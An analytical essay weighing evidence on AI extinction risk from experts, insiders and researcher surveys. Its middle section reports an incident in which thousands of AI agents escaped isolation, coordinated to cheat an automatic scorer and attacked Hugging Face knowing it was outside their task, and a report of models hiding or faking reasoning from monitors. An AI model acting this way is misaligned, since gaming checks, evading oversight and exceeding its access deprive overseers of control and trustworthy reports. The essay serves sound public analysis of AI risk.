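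These conditions apply to intuition, and a worried researcher may be relying on an argument instead. An argument can be sound even if its author has had no practice with feedback. But other people then have to check its premises, and most of the people best placed to check those for the last two steps don't work in AI.

### Looking for the home expert

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work. Pauling is the leading example in *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2019) of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well, and Pauling had neither in medicine.

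Trespassing is harder to spot when a question belongs to several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized". One of his examples is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether AI will cause a mass extinction is at least as hybridized a question. Ballantyne thinks that someone who recognises a question as hybridized but has mastered only one of the fields should either learn the others or stop giving confident answers. He considers three defences a trespasser might offer and thinks they seldom succeed.

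The first defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. A builder might say that what virologists know doesn't matter, because a superintelligent system would find ways to kill that no virologist has thought of. That may be true, but the builder hasn't thought of them either, so has no evidence about how well they would work. The second defence is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter. Anyone who says this has to explain why well-informed people such as Hinton and LeCun are still arguing about it.

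The third defence is that skills carry over from one field to another, and sometimes they do. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. The boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit the target when the experimenters changed its depth. But he also cites research showing that people often fail to transfer skills between fields and wrongly think they have succeeded. A builder who is good at reasoning about software may feel just as confident when reasoning about governments.

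Ballantyne notes in a footnote that experts can speak about a hybridized question without trespassing if they make their claims conditional. Christiano does this when he says he expects a permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without better methods. Builders would tell the public more by giving separate estimates for the first two steps, and leaving the others to other people, than by giving a single probability of doom. Engineers trespass equally whether they say that society would cope or that it wouldn't.

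Safety researchers have the best claim to be the experts on AI's dangers, because studying those dangers is their job and many of them read widely outside computer science. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers, people who judge questions outside their own field, have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit, but also need a good sense of whom to defer to and when. A safety researcher who consults virologists about viruses would meet that standard better than one who works everything out alone.

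But Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to decide where a field begins and ends. If safety researchers decide, a critic who rejects their basic concepts will count as an outsider. Ballantyne dismisses astrology without having mastered it, so he can't insist that every critic first become an insider. He does warn that it is easy to call a field worthless and much harder to be right about it. Safety researchers therefore have a fair claim to be heard first on the first two steps, but there is probably no expert to defer to whose field covers the claim as a whole.

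### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes people who produce knowledge about a technology as less certain of it than people who use or manage the technology and rely on their results. MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance, drew uncertainty as a curve with a dip in the middle. Uncertainty is high among the producers, because they have seen what can go wrong, lowest among the users and managers, and higher again among people who are further removed or hostile. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to expect that those who know a technology best will trust it most and those who know nothing about it will fear it. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe described the producers' uncertainty in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them", though she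 still relies on them to plan for the future.

If AI fits this pattern, the public should be less reassured by confident people who buy, sell or manage AI systems than by confident people who train them. There is a little evidence on each side. Fortune (2026) quotes one insider's impression that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), several employees of leading companies said that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. Both could be right if the senior employees in the first account are researchers, since executives who no longer run experiments might fall into the trough.

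The trough concerns whether a technology is reliable, not whether it will kill everyone. An engineer who sees a model fail at simple tasks every day may doubt both that people can control it and that it could take over anything.

Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found the diagram too simple for another reason. Several groups build a large climate model, so it is hard to say who produces the knowledge and who only uses it. Modellers were also sometimes worse than some users at noticing their own models' shortcomings. Large AI models have many builders too, and an engineer who prepares the training data may know little about how colleagues test the finished system. Each builder is therefore close to only part of the technology, and a well-placed outsider may notice problems that the builders have missed.

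### What AI experts know about safety research

Field measured how worried AI experts were and how much they knew about safety research. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% responded. Of the 111 respondents, 73 were academics, 18 worked in industry and 10 were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which Field ran the survey.

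Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. People in the second tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they tended to favour more caution.

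In the most widely quoted result, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the body of the paper gives 77%). But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to about 120%, so roughly a fifth of respondents or more must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, because someone can think a danger deserves attention and still think that others exaggerate it. The 78% is therefore evidence that these experts took the subject seriously, but it reveals very little about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

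The groups differed a good deal. The table gives their average agreement, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at research than the best scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
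| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were the closest thing in the sample to builders, and on average they leaned towards thinking the risks were overstated. This doesn't fit well with the idea that building AI makes people afraid of it. But "industry" could mean a leading AI company or the data team at a bank, and very few people responded. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, rounded, so it seems that only seven of the ten answered these questions.

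Field's other main finding was that many experts hardly knew the safety literature. One example is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew less about such concepts tended to be less concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

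Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments and less from rejecting them. This is plausible for the off switch, because someone who has never heard why an AI system might resist being shut down has little reason to doubt that the switch will work. If learning the arguments does make people more concerned, the calm of those who haven't read the literature should count for less.

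But the figures fit just as well if people who are already worried seek out the literature. In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their opinions again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. That is weak evidence against the idea that the arguments persuade whoever reads them, though a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for studying a subject.

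Treating familiarity as a sign of being right raises a further problem. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised machine learning technique, were more likely to say that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to be worth worrying about. The correlation was 0.28, almost as strong as any that Field found between knowing safety concepts and being worried. Anyone who concludes from the safety correlations that knowledge produces concern should also conclude from this one that it produces calm. More probably, people learn the concepts their colleagues use and pick up some of their opinions too.

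All these correlations are weak. The strongest between safety knowledge and any belief Field measured was −0.30, for the statement about turning AI off, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether people thought researchers should be concerned. The 15% who trusted the off switch despite knowing about scalable oversight were probably three or four people. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The AI Impacts survey is a better place to look for such a pattern because it is much larger and also compared people by how much they had thought about the issue.

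### What only insiders can see

Field did not ask survey respondents whether they had used an unreleased model, though such use may be the most important thing that sets some builders apart. In August 2026 Anthropic described a system called Model 2, which was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Someone who works with such a system every day has evidence about the first two steps that outsiders cannot get by reading.

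More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills for an Axios report published on November 24, 2026. They said many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. They also said some of the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. If so, some of the feedback that builders rely on has already become wicked in Hogarth's sense. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

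The report is good evidence that such doubts are common enough for a journalist to find two dozen people who know about them. We can't tell from it what share of employees have them, because nobody knows how many people Mills would have had to ask at random to find that many. Thinking a model is unsafe to release also doesn't mean expecting it to kill everyone. An employee might worry that criminals would use it to break into banks, in which case keeping it inside the company would solve much of the problem. The companies' answers don't contradict the employees. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

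People outside AI companies have had one unusually good look at what insiders see. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face during a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

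They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and had unintentionally given many of them exercises that were impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their main project was finding a general way to cheat the automatic scoring system, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring system worked. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% took part, even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as wrong and outside their task.

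LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, and the investigators' findings partly support him, since the agents communicated through a shared software store that wasn't designed to keep users apart. But he also said that the agents did what people had asked, which is hard to reconcile with reasoning in which they recognised that the attack was outside their task. A better sandbox might have contained them without changing what they tried to do. More reassuringly, Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary with the same title that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool a scoring program, and they never found a general way to do it.

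All of this is evidence about the second step, because it shows that a company can lose control of many agents for several days and that the agents can cooperate in ways nobody planned. It provides much less evidence about the third step, except that people intervened and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, and none about the fourth.

### When the evidence becomes public

OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day that the investigators released their 91-page account, according to Fortune (2026). The public could then read much of what had alarmed people inside the company. Whether those people's alarm should still count as evidence depends on what it was based on.

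The outsider in the worked example put the risk at 2.08%. An OpenAI employee then tells her that something alarming has happened but that he can't say what. She gives this a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her estimate to 5.05%. When reports of the incident are published, she reads them and decides that such an incident is twice as likely if the risk is 10% as if it is 0.1%. If the employee's alarm came entirely from this incident, and she can interpret it as well as he can, his alarm is no longer additional evidence. Anyone who saw the incident would have been just as alarmed whichever figure was true, so his testimony, given the incident, has a likelihood ratio of 1. She should go back to her original odds and apply only the ratio of 2, which gives about 3.4%.

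Reading the published reports lowered her estimate, because until then she had to allow for the possibility that he had seen something worse. If she multiplied both ratios, she would count the same incident twice and reach 6.7%. The public makes this mistake whenever it treats an employee's warning and the published incident behind it as separate reasons to worry.

In practice, the employee's testimony probably keeps some of its value. He may interpret the records better than she can because he has read thousands of others like them, and Kahneman and Klein would expect practice to help with this sort of judgement. If that makes his alarm worth a further ratio of 1.5, her estimate rises to about 4.3%. He may also have seen things that the reports leave out. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the dates they could examine. Their remit excluded how the behaviour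 arose in training and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although they said it had cut nothing else important to their conclusions except where noted.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model behind the attack as an internal prototype not intended for release. The investigators could not question the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could no longer use it either. The insiders' remaining advantage in understanding that model was mostly their records and memories of it.

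It is hard to judge from outside how much the missing material matters, but the researchers' return visits give some indication. OpenAI invited the three researchers back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data, and each time they expanded and revised their findings considerably. Readers of the published version may be in the same position as the researchers after their first visit, with conclusions that more data would change. One of the researchers wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident had surprised her, and called it a major warning shot. Her surprise is stronger evidence than a longtime insider's alarm, because she went in with an outsider's knowledge and came out more worried. However, she already worked on AI risk professionally, so she may have been more inclined to worry than most visitors.

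The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. If companies did this, an employee who warned the public could say whether the logs contained what worried them. The warning would add little unless it was about something the logs left out. It could then add a lot, but the public would again have only the employee's word for it.

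## The AI Impacts surveys and what their 5% means

The public can't judge from one employee's word, however reliable, how many colleagues share the worry. A survey can measure this if the people running it choose respondents without regard to their opinions. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Earlier surveys, including Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's in 2012 and 2013, have had far less attention. When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey did produce a 5% figure, but the headlines misdescribed it.

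### Who received the survey

For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they found about 21,800 names and 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 didn't work. Of the 18,459 people who could have received the invitation, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The smaller 2022 round went to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 replied.

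In the headlines, "researchers" means people chosen this way. A doctoral student with one conference paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory, and an engineer at a leading company who never publishes is left out. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. So the survey covers AI researchers in the broad sense, and probably only a small share of them build the most capable systems.

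The team tried to attract people with no special interest in the subject. In a pilot, they offered about 1,000 researchers $50 each and another 1,000 nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes. They also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it named some of the authors and linked to previous surveys, so recipients could have found out more.

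To keep the survey short, the software showed each person a random selection of the questions. It also randomly assigned different wordings of the same question to different people. The random assignment of wordings is the most useful feature of the design because the groups should have had much the same opinions to begin with, so any large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

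### Four questions about extinction

Everyone got one question about the long run. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

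Later, each person got one of three further questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One named "future AI advances" as the cause, another named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third named AI advances again but covered only the next 100 years. The table combines figures from the published paper with means from the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

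| Question | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Share giving at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | not asked | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | not asked | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% | 51% |
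| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | not asked | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues sometimes describe the last column as the share who gave *more* than 10%. That can't be right for the question about control, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. The difference between "more than 10%" and "at least 10%" matters because 10% is a common answer.

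The median was 5%, but researchers' answers varied widely. On the question about AI advances, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The mean was three times the median because some people gave very high figures, as in the example of the nine researchers. Even on the question with the lowest mean, one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

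The median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, even though the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. People like to answer in round numbers. If many of them say exactly 5%, the median can stay there while the answers above and below it change a good deal.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Of those asked, 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers therefore seem to regard extinction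 as a real possibility but think the public worries about AI for the wrong reasons.

### When the part is larger than the whole

The 10% median, double the others, came from the narrower question about loss of control. This is odd because the broader question includes every case the narrower one does. If AI wipes out humanity because nobody can control it, then AI advances have caused human extinction. The broader question also covers cases where control never fails, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI system to design a virus. Anyone who gives the narrower event 10% should therefore give the broader one at least 10%.

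As a group, the researchers judged part of the risk to be more probable than the whole. The 661 people asked about loss of control gave a mean of 19.4%, while the 1,321 asked about AI advances in general gave 16.2%. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But people were assigned to the questions at random, and with samples of this size and spread, chance would produce a gap in the means that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 answers were also higher for loss of control.

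Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. People often find an event more believable when they hear how it might happen, although each added detail can only make it less probable. Respondents can imagine losing control of a powerful machine more easily than "AI advances" because it is a familiar story.

A more charitable explanation is that the question about control is awkwardly worded, and some respondents may have assumed that control would be lost and estimated only how likely that would be to end in extinction. Their estimates of the whole risk could be much lower than the answers they gave. The published figures don't show how many respondents read the question that way.

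The question that everyone answered doesn't fit either. Its mean answer was only 9%, even though "extremely bad" is a broader category than extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumed that very capable machines will exist, which should make disaster more likely if anything. The answers would be consistent if respondents thought weaker AI was more dangerous, but it seems unlikely that many did. The format is a more plausible cause. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so any probability they gave to disaster had to come from another outcome, a constraint that doesn't apply when people write a single number.

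Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three extinction questions as "mostly consistent", which is fair for rough purposes. The outsider in the earlier example was deciding whether the risk was 10% or 0.1%, and all four medians are far closer to 10%. But she shouldn't give any weight to the difference between 5% and 10%, because a change of wording was enough to produce it.

### Every task or every job

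A much larger gap appeared when the team asked about dates. Most respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would become feasible, but the team instead asked some about "full automation of labor", defined as the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, or soon will.

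The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The gap was 69 years, down from 104 years in 2022. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, with high-level machine intelligence at 2027 and full automation of labour at 2037.

Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the reason, but the two sets of questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may well have made them more cautious. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that the word "occupation" may have made people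 think of physical work, or of when employers would actually replace their staff, although both questions asked only about feasibility.

Even with the same definition, the question format had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated the probability at fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years.

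This weakens the 5% in two ways. First, people whose dates move by decades because of a word do not have a settled view of the future, and they probably have no settled probability of extinction either. Grace and colleagues accept this, and count these effects as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. Second, it is unclear what respondents had in mind when they assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Someone who expected it in about 20 years might reasonably have thought it more dangerous than someone who expected it in 90, because 90 years would leave far more time to prepare.

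### Loaded questions and vague outcomes

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

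The assumption makes one of the four questions hard to interpret. If a respondent thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, that is a 2.5% chance of disaster by that route. A newspaper that reports the 5% without the "if" doubles that respondent's estimate. But the other three questions contain no such assumption, and their medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, so the assumption can't have produced the 5%. By the time people reached those questions, though, they had spent several minutes thinking about superhuman machines, which may have affected their answers.

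Dietterich goes too far in saying that almost any result could support alarm. Respondents could answer 0%, and a median of 0% would have reassured many people. The survey also gave them many chances to express other opinions. Grace points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that half of them answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. Of those asked about these dangers, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

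His other complaint is harder to answer. He doubts that most people who fill in such a survey analyse the risk carefully, and nobody asked them to justify their figures. He would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk properly. Grace doesn't claim that the answers are careful forecasts. She told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers regard the risk as a concern. Both can be right, since people can report in a quarter of an hour that they are worried, even though that is much too little time to work out whether the worry is justified.

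Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, and he thinks such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. But a more specific question wouldn't necessarily have produced lower estimates, since the only version that named even a rough mechanism, loss of control, got the highest figures.

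Grace concedes that the outcome is vague. She added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, nobody knows how much of the probability in each answer was for everyone dying. She suspects this part may have been small, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster and the AI researchers she hears from often seem more worried about things other than extinction. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore report a probability that, by her account, the survey didn't measure.

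Other critics point to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund financed the 2023 survey, and Scientific American links AI Impacts' funding to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human existence. Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of the survey's funding went to respondents to reduce bias. The team also registered its analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers, so critics can check the calculations. These steps don't prevent bias in a team's choice of questions, which is closer to Dietterich's concern.

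### How much non-response could hide

Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about the next 100 years because the software showed it to only a quarter of them. Some critics mistakenly concluded that the rest had skipped it. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding questions about themselves and those that required written answers. Of those who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it.

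Grace also works out the worst case. If the 5% who dropped out were all among the least worried, the true median would be at the 47.5th percentile of the answers given. If the least worried 5% of those remaining had also skipped the extinction question, it would be at about the 45th. The answer at both points is still 5%. This defence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of those who started the survey finished it. By the same reasoning, the true median that year could have been as low as the 32nd percentile. But dropouts could hardly have affected the 2023 medians, which were the same as those in 2022, so dropouts probably didn't distort the 2022 figures much either.

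The 85% who never answered are a bigger problem. Their opinions might be quite different from those of the people who did, which would cause non-response bias. If half of the people who answered are concerned, meaning they put the risk at 5% or more, could the true share among everyone invited be only a quarter?

It could, if concerned people answered three times as often as the others. A quarter of the 18,459 people is about 4,615, and the other three quarters are about 13,844. Half of the 2,778 respondents is 1,389. So 1,389 of the 4,615 concerned people must have answered, which is 30%, and 1,389 of the 13,844 others, which is 10%. The general rule is Bayes' rule rearranged, with a reply as the evidence:

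how many times as often the concerned must answer = observed odds ÷ true odds

Here the observed odds are 1 to 1 and the true odds are 1 to 3, so the ratio between them is 3. The table shows the ratio that other true shares would require.

| True share of concerned researchers | How many times as often they must answer | Response rate of the concerned | Response rate of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
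| 50% | 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 19% | 13% |
| 25% | 3 | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 75% | 8% |
| 7.5% | 12 | 100% | 8% |

The true share of concerned researchers could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the people who didn't reply were concerned, to 92.5%, if all of them were. Among those who replied, the share was slightly above half, with 57.8% giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance on the question that everyone got. If the true share were only a quarter, concerned researchers must have been about four times as likely to reply as the others.

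Such a large difference would be hard to explain. Most people who didn't take part never opened the survey, so they saw only the invitation, which didn't mention risk. Another 492 people opened it and left without answering anything. Even if all of them were unconcerned, including them would lower the share of concerned people from 50% to about 42%, which is still well above 25%.

People who work on AI safety tend to know Grace's survey and be keen to take it, which might have affected who responded. She agrees that they were probably more likely to respond. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats that as a rough upper limit on how many came from the safety community. Some people with the opposite view also choose not to respond. In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a link to explain why they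 hadn't taken part. Only 12 people used it, and two of them said they didn't want to encourage what they expected such research to lead to. One reason given was that attention to long-term risks comes at the expense of present problems.

The team used public career information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't responded. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among nonrespondents, so the survey underrepresents the group that includes most builders. On the extinction questions, people in industry and academia gave the same median of 5%. Researchers in Asia were less likely to respond, and respondents who earned their first degree there gave a median of 10%, so a more representative sample might have been slightly more worried. These comparisons do little to answer the main objection, because a public profile doesn't show what someone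 thinks about extinction.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that busy senior people tend to do the same, leaving a sample of junior ones. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond, but this made little difference to the results. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that 59% of those authors gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Experience may matter a little more, since the figure was 48% among people with 20 or more years in their field. Mitchell also complained that the team had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and comparisons within the sample can't show how researchers who publish there would have answered.

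A response rate of 15% is not unusual for a survey like this. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A later survey of AI researchers, led from University College London, got 4%. A typical response rate doesn't rule out bias, but there is a fairly strong case against a large bias, based on the vague invitation, the payment and the size of the difference that would be needed.

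### The 5% of people who had hardly thought about it

Grace's best evidence against the objection comes from the respondents least interested in the subject. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest answer, "very little", came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and the next, "a little", meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. People who gave either answer put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Somebody who can't remember thinking about a subject is unlikely to have taken a survey to raise the alarm about it, and more likely took it for the $50.

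So the 5% doesn't come from a worried minority, but the same finding makes it less valuable as *expert* opinion. The public wants to know what researchers think because researchers know things that outsiders don't, and these respondents had apparently never applied that knowledge to the question. A respondent with a minute to estimate an unfamiliar and frightening risk may choose 5% because it seems a sensible way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If they would have given the same number whether the true risk was 10% or 0.1%, their answer is no evidence about the risk.

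Grace considers the related worry that people write 5% when they mean something far smaller. She replies that someone whose real guess was one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and that it would be strange for 5% to mean almost nothing when so many others wrote 10% or 50%. (In a separate study, members of the public gave far lower figures when the question's format changed.) Her reply works for people who had a tiny probability in mind, but not for people who had no estimate until the survey asked for one.

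Researchers who had thought about the issue "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extinction or disempowerment a median of 9%. As with the similar pattern Field found, they may have been worried before they gave it much thought, and Grace and colleagues say the result is hard to interpret. The difference disappears on the question with five outcomes, where both groups gave an extremely bad outcome a median of 5%. Those who had thought more gave an extremely good outcome 15%, against 10% for the rest. People who think about advanced AI may come to expect larger effects in both directions, rather than simply becoming afraid of it.

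For the outsider in the earlier example, the survey is therefore good evidence of how widespread concern is, but much weaker evidence about the risk itself. Someone who was reassured by the belief that nobody in AI worries loses that reassurance, but someone who already assumed that most researchers wouldn't rule out a disaster learns very little from the 5% figure.

### Answers from October 2023

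The most recent published answers are more than three years old. Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In a post dated October 31, 2025, AI Impacts was still promising to publish the results soon, but they had not appeared by early December 2026.

The 2023 respondents answered eleven months after ChatGPT's release. They had not seen OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face or read Coxon's warning and Hubinger's reply. During 2026 some businesses began to let AI agents contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), so more researchers have now watched such systems act with little supervision. Anyone who cites the 5% as AI researchers' current view is assuming that none of this changed their minds.

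In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% of AI researchers preferred slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The surveys asked different questions, so the two figures can't measure how far opinion has moved.

The small change in researchers' risk estimates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is another reason for caution. In that time, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed the statement on extinction, and the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved 13 years earlier. But their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances stayed at 5%, and the mean rose by only half a percentage point.

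## Why other surveys of researchers give different pictures

AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey in September 2026, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In December 2024, researchers gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances, up from 5% in October 2023. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

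A small shift in opinion could have doubled the median. In 2023, 47% of the people who got this question already answered 10% or more, so the median would have doubled if another three or four in every hundred had moved up to 10%. The sample also changed. The team emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10% compared with 15% the year before. They kept 1,580 of the replies after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where the team finds people to survey.

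Other surveys from the same period report figures that seem to conflict with a median of 5% or 10%, mostly because they asked different people, named different outcomes and allowed different forms of answer. In one, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In another, experts gave 18 separate AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

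### One greatest worry each

The 3% comes from the largest survey of AI researchers so far, which a team at University College London ran in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe the survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, without offering payment, and analysed 4,260 responses.

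O'Donovan's team gives the London survey's response rate as 7.6%, but that counts the 7,595 people who *started* it. Only 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited, and the analysis includes 4,260, or 4.3%. About 14% of the people invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey finished it. Non-response bias could therefore be larger in the London survey, and the team assumes that people who like answering such questions are not perfectly representative of the field.

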